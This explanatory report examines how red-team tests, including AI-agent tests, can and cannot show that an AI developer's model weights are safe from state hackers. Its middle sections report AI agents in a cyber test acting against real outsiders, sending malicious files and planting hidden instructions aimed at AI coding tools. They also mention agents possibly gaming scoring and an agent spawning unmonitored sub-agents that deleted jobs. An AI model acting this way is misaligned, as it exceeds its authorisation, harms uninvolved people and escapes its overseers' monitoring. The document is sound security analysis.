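AI can change the gap even if testers and states both use it. The ratio between their resources may stay the same, but the chance that a test finds a given attack path changes.

The two consultants work for three weeks, or six person-weeks in total, while the state has 104,000 person-weeks. Suppose AI makes both sides twenty times as productive. Suppose also that finding a path takes a certain amount of searching on average, with the same chance of success each week.

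| Average search needed to find the path | Consultants without AI | Consultants with AI | State without AI | State with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 person-weeks | 1% | 21% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 50,000 person-weeks | About 0.01% | 0.2% | 88% | Almost 100% |
| 1 million person-weeks | Under 0.001% | About 0.01% | 10% | 88% |

AI can narrow the gap on some paths and open it on others. It makes the consultants far more likely to find the moderately hard path, which the state would have found anyway, and the company is safer if it fixes that path. But AI also helps the state find the hardest path, which used to be beyond most state operations. The consultants still have almost no chance of finding that one.

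The factor of twenty is an assumption, and the true figure probably differs between tasks. Agents seem to help most with searching large amounts of software. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, Chinese-speaking operators who included undergraduates used Claude to search the built-in software of network equipment. One of their workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. At that rate, even if only a third were usable, the operators would get about 50 a year, enough to maintain a stock of 50 exploits that each lasted a year.

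### Finding flaws faster than anyone fixes them

A test improves security only when someone acts on the results, and agents may find flaws faster than people can fix them. CyberScoop's *Here’s how cyber heavyweights in the US and UK are dealing with Claude Mythos* describes a warning from three industry bodies, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, that attackers using AI would probably overwhelm organisations in the near term. An attacker can use a new flaw immediately, while a large company has to test a fix and get approval before installing it. Ellis, who had written about the shrinking lifetime of flaws, said AI tools were succeeding largely in places where defenders had stopped looking, such as routers whose makers no longer exist, which leaves nobody to fix them.

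Suppose Larkspur's agents report 100 flaws a month, 82 of them real, and its engineers can fix 30. After a year, Larkspur would have a list of more than 600 unfixed flaws in its own systems. A spy who stole the list would no longer need to search for flaws, which is the danger F5's customers now face. Larkspur should guard the list almost as carefully as it guards its weights.

Larkspur can also choose what to fix first. A thief usually has to exploit several flaws in a row to reach the weights, so one repair can block an entire attack. Agents can help Larkspur choose if it asks them to connect flaws into complete attacks instead of rewarding them for the number of flaws they report.

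### Testers that leave the test

Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises, and a similar incident occurred at AISI. On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems and found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Agents sent people malicious files and planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding tools. According to *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), the attempts failed and AISI knew of no resulting harm. The activity had begun on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed it.

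To measure what these agents could do, AISI had given them internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters, so they did not break out of anything. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. A human tester would expect written rules of engagement before starting. If agents misbehaved at the same rate in Larkspur's 299 runs, about 25 runs would involve actions against outsiders. Clear prohibitions should lower that number, but instructions alone are not enough protection for the outsiders, who never agreed to take part.

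The incident also weakens the statistical argument for running hundreds of tests, which assumes that each run is a separate attempt. Some of AISI's agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. An agent that figures out the scoring might also be credited with a success without attacking the network. Larkspur would need to confirm that its runs were isolated before quoting a success rate.

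AISI is adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls, and has searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Companies that use agents should do much the same. However, the rules that make AI testing acceptable also make it less like an attack by a state. An agent without internet access can't test whether staff would open a malicious email or whether a supplier's software offers a way in. If Larkspur's agent had internet access and found a password for a supplier's software, it could log in within seconds, but the two companies might need weeks to agree on who could authorise that step.

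### Which gaps shrink, stay and widen

| Gap between testers and a state | Likely effect of AI-run tests | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labour on permitted network routes | Shrinks | Agents make it affordable to look for moderately hard paths. |
| Waiting for temporary mistakes | Shrinks | An agent that runs all year is at work whenever someone leaves a server unpatched. |
| Zero-days | Shrinks for common software | Testers can search for their own flaws instead of buying exploits. |
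| Getting the weights out unnoticed | Could shrink | Agents can keep trying for as long as a slow theft would take. |
| Secret methods and long-held access | Stays | A model can't give a testing firm a place inside a telephone network. |
| Altered hardware | Stays | Agents can examine software but not an extra circuit on a board. |
| Physical entry and close access | Stays | Someone still has to go to the building, with permission. |
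| Recruiting insiders | Stays or widens | States can use AI to choose people to approach, and testers may not bribe them. |
| Coming back after detection | Widens if the test stops at the first alarm | States can rebuild their tools automatically. |
| Suppliers and neighbours | Probably widens | Clients will restrict agents that might attack outsiders. |

If agents find real zero-days, clients will need fewer white cards. A real exploit also leaves traces that a card doesn't, so defenders get a fair chance to notice it. But testers will still need cards for flaws that only a state's specialists could find. A client that stops using cards because its agents are good at hacking would be testing against a weaker attacker than before.

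The judgement on recruitment is less certain. The Russian-speaking operator broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and combined guest records with data from guests' devices to choose further targets. The operator wanted to hack those people, but a spy service could use the same information to find an engineer with debts or a sick relative. Larkspur could ask an AI agent to list what strangers can learn about its staff from public sources, which would show who is easiest to find. The list would be incomplete because Larkspur could not lawfully steal hotel records.

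Agents could improve RAND's tests from inside the protected area more than almost any other kind of test. Unlike RAND's automatic program, an agent could invent new ways to get data out, and it could keep trying for 15 months, the time a thief might need to remove a compressed model. But Larkspur would be putting a skilled attacker next to its weights and asking it to find a way out, and agents elsewhere have gone beyond what their tests were meant to cover. It would be safer to start with a replica that holds random data and has no live internet connection. If the agent finds a way out, an engineer can check by hand whether the same one exists in the real area.

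## What a test result can support and how to state it

Companies often make false claims when they describe the results of sound tests, whether people or AI agents ran them. The statement "Four testers spent twelve weeks on our network and did not reach the weights" may be true and useful, but it does not follow that "We are secure against nation-states."

### Claims that a test can support

Five kinds of claim can rest directly on what a red team did. The examples are from Larkspur.

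| Claim | Example | What the testers need to show |
|---|---|---|
| A named weakness exists | Anyone on the office network can run commands on the build server | That the attack works on the real system or an identical copy |
| A stated attacker failed by stated routes | Four people with a researcher's laptop did not reach the weights over the network in twelve weeks | Which routes they attacked, for how long, and what stopped them |
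| Defenders detected certain actions within a certain time | Staff reported 18 of 20 suspicious logins within an hour | When the clock started, and which defenders knew about the test |
| A fix works | The old password trick no longer fools the help desk | That the old attack and variations on it now fail |
| One layer holds even if others fall | Testers who already had a researcher's laptop could not get past the access system | Which layers the client counted as broken, and how long the testers attacked the one that was left |

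The first claim is the strongest, because a single successful attack proves it. It stays true until someone fixes the weakness.

Claims about detection depend on the number of trials. If staff report 18 of 20 suspicious logins, their true reporting rate for logins of that kind could be from 68% to 99%. Claims about detection speed also depend on when timing starts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report of the same name, describes contractors who obtained a key that let them use several models, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it, but they had been able to use Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Both figures are accurate, but quoting only the first would make the company seem much quicker to detect the access than it was.

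To show that a fix works, testers should first repeat the attack on an unfixed copy. If it fails there too, they have made a mistake, and its failure on the repaired system is not evidence that the fix works. They should then vary the attack, because an engineer may have blocked one command without fixing the flaw it exploited.

### Estimating an attacker's costs from a failed test

If a company pays testers $100,000 and they fail to break in, it doesn't follow that breaking in costs more than $100,000, though companies sometimes draw that conclusion. The testers may have been unlucky, so even attackers exactly like them might succeed on the same budget.

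Suppose that every dollar buys the same small chance of success and that getting in costs C dollars on average. The chance of spending x dollars and still failing is then e^(−x/C). If C were below about $33,000, a team that spent $100,000 would fail less than 5% of the time. So if the team does fail, the test gives a 95% lower bound of about $33,000 on the average cost, a third of what the client paid.

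Useful bounds are expensive to establish. RAND's scale puts the budget of a state's routine operation at $10 million. To show that the average cost of breaking in is at least that much, the client would have to see about $30 million of attacks fail. Even then, an attacker with $10 million might still get in 63% of the time. Pushing that chance below 10% would take about $284 million of failed attacks, all by attackers with the same skills and methods as the one the client fears.

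A state also faces different costs from the testers. It may already own an exploit that the testers would have had to develop, and it can choose the cheapest route. If breaking into the network would cost $5 million but an engineer would accept a $200,000 bribe, $5 million is not a lower bound on the cost of stealing the weights. If the testers fail to get in, the result therefore gives at most a rough lower bound on cost, for one kind of attacker using the routes they tried. A successful break-in is more informative about cost, because if testers get in for $60,000, anyone who learns their path can probably repeat it for less.

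### A template for an honest finding

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's August report for the AI evaluation group METR. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* sets a good example by stating its limits before any findings. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. They also disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but that it made no redactions and they did not change their conclusions.

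A red-team report could begin in the same way. To let outsiders judge a result, it should give:

1. the goal, the dates and the exact system or stand-in that the testers attacked
2. the testers' number, experience, budget and working weeks, and whether they earned more for getting in
3. every route that the contract ruled out, and every supplier or landlord that refused permission
4. every white card that the client granted or refused
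5. the time the testers spent on each permitted route, how far they got and what stopped them
6. what the defenders noticed, how long it took them, and which of them knew about the test
7. how many planted weaknesses the testers found, and out of how many
8. the most capable attacker that the result covers
9. what has changed since the test, and a date after which nobody should quote the result
10. who paid for the test, and who could edit or block the report.

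The expiry date matters more for an AI developer than for most companies. According to the blog, Anthropic named three trends that make weights harder to protect over time. New computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies, models improve faster than defences do, and closing legitimate ways to copy a model's abilities makes theft more attractive.

Suppose Larkspur repairs its help desk and its backup link, hires a new team and announces that "an elite team could not reach our weights". With the template filled in, the announcement might become:

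> Over twelve weeks in spring 2026, four testers from an outside firm tried and failed to read a marker file stored beside our model weights. They started with a researcher's laptop and password, and could attack our own network and deceive staff by email and telephone. They spent 31 of their 48 person-weeks on our access system and only three on the weight server, so we draw no conclusion about the server. They found six of the ten weaknesses that we had planted, and our staff first noticed the testers on day 23. We did not allow bribes, threats, entry to buildings or attacks on suppliers, and nobody looked for altered hardware. The result is some evidence that we could keep out a small criminal group using the same methods, but not that we could keep out an intelligence service. We plan to replace the access system in January 2027, and nobody should rely on this result after that.

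The new version replaces the word "elite", which a reader cannot check, with numbers. It is also much less impressive, so a rival with a worse test and a vaguer press release may look safer. Larkspur's customers and investors could reduce this problem by asking every developer for the same ten items.

Publishing the details could also help attackers. Larkspur can safely say that it didn't test its suppliers, since a state would probably assume so, but it should not name the server where the testers got furthest. Its board and any regulator could receive the full version. But redaction also makes a report harder to rely on. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten controls that protect the company's weights and discloses that the company redacted its caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. Naming them might point attackers to the weakest controls, but without the names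 a reader can't fully rely on any of the ten. An outside reviewer who had seen all the caveats could at least tell the public whether they change the overall conclusion.

### Combining tests with other evidence

Even a well-written finding covers only part of the question, but an assurance case can combine it with other evidence. An assurance case is an argument that breaks a main claim into smaller ones, attaches evidence to each and lists possible rebuttals. Engineers use similar arguments, called safety cases, for railways and nuclear plants.

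Larkspur's main claim might be that a routine state operation, with 100 people, a year and $10 million, would probably fail to copy its weights.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Few people can open the weights | Design reviewers checked the access list, which Larkspur had cut from 50 names to 10 | Whoever runs the login system can add an eleventh |
| Little software can reach them | An inventory shows 20 programs on the weight server, down from 200 | One of the 20 comes from a supplier that won't share its code |
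| They cannot leave quickly | Engineers measured how much data gets through the hardware limiter in a day | A thief could compress the weights or carry out a disk |
| The layers fail separately | Testers attacked each layer with the other three counted as broken | A state's zero-day might open two layers at once |
| Somebody would notice a slow theft | Staff caught most of the transfers that testers planted | Some machines may have no monitoring |

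Red-team results directly support only the last two claims. The others rest on reviews, inventories and measurements, which can be stronger evidence than a failed attack. Suppose each program on the weight server has an independent 1% chance of containing a flaw that a state could use. With 200 programs, the chance of at least one such flaw is 87%. If a team with a 5% chance of finding an existing flaw reports a clean result, that chance falls only to 86%. Removing 180 of the programs lowers it to 18%. The remaining programs may be riskier than average, but removal reduces the risk by so much more that Larkspur should probably remove software before it pays for another test.

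Hardware limits have a similar advantage. Testers who fail to send out a terabyte may have been unskilled, but a limiter that passes only 137 megabytes a day restricts any thief, however skilled. This holds only if nobody has altered the limiter and no other line leads out. Larkspur can inspect the limiters for tampering and have a red team look for other lines.

The rebuttals are the most useful part of the case because they show Larkspur what to test next and keep it from treating a large amount of evidence as proof. Four well-supported claims do not make up for one unanswered rebuttal if a thief could use that gap to steal the weights. The five claims are also not independent. If one administrator controls the login system, the limiter and the monitoring, bribing that person could invalidate three of the claims.

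A company that writes its own case will tend to think of rebuttals it can answer. Larkspur could pay an outsider for each new rebuttal that its engineers accept. It could also draw rebuttals from real incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) describes an AI agent that an Anthropic employee ran on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that no monitor covered, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Staff found out because of the deletions. Anthropic acknowledged that its offline monitoring still didn't cover every employee or every use of such clusters. An agent that quietly read files might have gone unnoticed, and any developer that relies on monitoring should answer that objection.

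### The reviews of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below RAND's SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was "even fully" at that level. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and that governments should require it.

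Anthropic disputed this account, saying RAND had carried out the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report, and later accounts differ in small ways. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) puts both companies below level 3. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) mentions RAND only as the author of the standard. It also notes that the level rates the companies, while the warning about hacking concerns their AI systems.

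Bad results should be stated with their limits too. These accounts omit when the review took place, which copies of which models the reviewers considered, and which of RAND's measures they found missing. There is also no mention in them of a simulated attack, so "highly vulnerable" seems to be a judgement about defences rather than a record of a successful break-in.

Anthropic's objection has some merit. An outside reviewer can't see the controls that the company keeps secret, so its true security level could be higher than the rating. The level could also be lower, because the reviewer can't see overlooked weaknesses either, such as an unpatched server. The objection is a reason to be less certain about the rating, but it isn't evidence that the company's security is better than the rating.

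On the narrower question of top intelligence services, the rating hardly matters, because Anthropic does not claim to stop them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February puts three groups outside the scope of its ASL-3 protections, the company's own standard for its more capable models:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, for example through new kinds of attack or by compromising insiders
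- about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can develop attacks using zero-days
- sophisticated insiders.

The company wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) excludes state attackers with new chains of zero-days from its scope. According to Faisal, the report says that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, is secure against such attackers, and that the company is investing heavily to reach that level of security. The report also disclosed an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and thezvi objected that the company was still taking only ASL-3 precautions.

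ASL-3 and SL3 cover different attackers. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal gangs. ASL-3 leaves out sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defines as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request it for a limited time. An engineer who could ask for one day's access would count, even with no hacking skill. This gap makes a rating of "at or just below" SL3 plausible even if the reviewers never saw inside the company. Anthropic's requirement that a second employee approve requests for access to the weights would still hinder such an engineer.

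In February Anthropic also described its ten controls, which include hourly logins for privileged accounts, a ban on unapproved software and limits on how fast data can leave sensitive areas. It explained the purpose of each, but its public list includes no test results. For example, it wrote that the data limits make a large theft slower and easier to detect, but it didn't give the rate. With the rate and the size of the weights, a reader could estimate how long a theft would take.

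Anthropic could narrow the dispute by letting reviewers in and asking them to mark each SL3 measure as met, missing or not examined. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research institute GovAI, argues in its summary that assessors placed inside a company can look more deeply at risks that depend on internal systems. Jurkovic and colleagues expect to do their future work for Anthropic under different terms, following a company announcement that described greater access for independent evaluators. Their review was about misaligned models, so it doesn't show how secure the model weights are.

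### Can anyone test a claim to SL5?

Commercial tests can't settle the disagreement among RAND's experts. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Suppose an optimist puts the chance that such an operation would find a way in at 5%, and a pessimist puts it at 99%. A clean result from a team with a 5% chance of finding that way in would barely change either figure. Even if a government team with a 90% chance also failed, the pessimist's figure should only fall to 91%. A break-in would settle the question for that system, but the optimist could blame a mistake in how the company had applied the measures.

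RAND's standard for SL5 is that a company could plausibly claim to stop "most" top-priority operations, but a company may face too few of them to test that claim. If a state tried three times in ten years and failed each time, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. It would take five known failures in a row to show, at the same confidence level, that the rate was below half. A company is also unlikely to know how many attempts it has faced, since the best ones are designed to go unnoticed.

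A test can, however, refute a claim to SL5. If four contractors reach the weights, the company is not at SL5. Larkspur could hire stronger teams, and its claim would deserve to be taken more seriously each time its defenses held. But a private team can at best imitate a routine state operation, not a top-priority one.

Tests can also settle some of the smaller disagreements behind the large one, such as whether a shielded room leaks readable signals. But they can't establish whether a spy service has already recruited someone who built the room. An SL5 claim therefore has to rest mostly on an assurance case, with tests of its individual parts. This fits RAND's wording, because whether a company could "plausibly" make a claim depends on how well its argument stands up to informed critics.

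An intelligence agency could supply some of those critics, and perhaps also attack the system using methods that no contractor has. It would probably not spend $1 billion on the exercise, and its methods might differ from those of the state that the company fears. It might also refuse to explain how it got in, because that would reveal methods it uses against other targets. Larkspur would then know that it had failed but not what to repair. Before the test, the two should agree on what the agency will disclose if it succeeds, even if that is only which layer failed.
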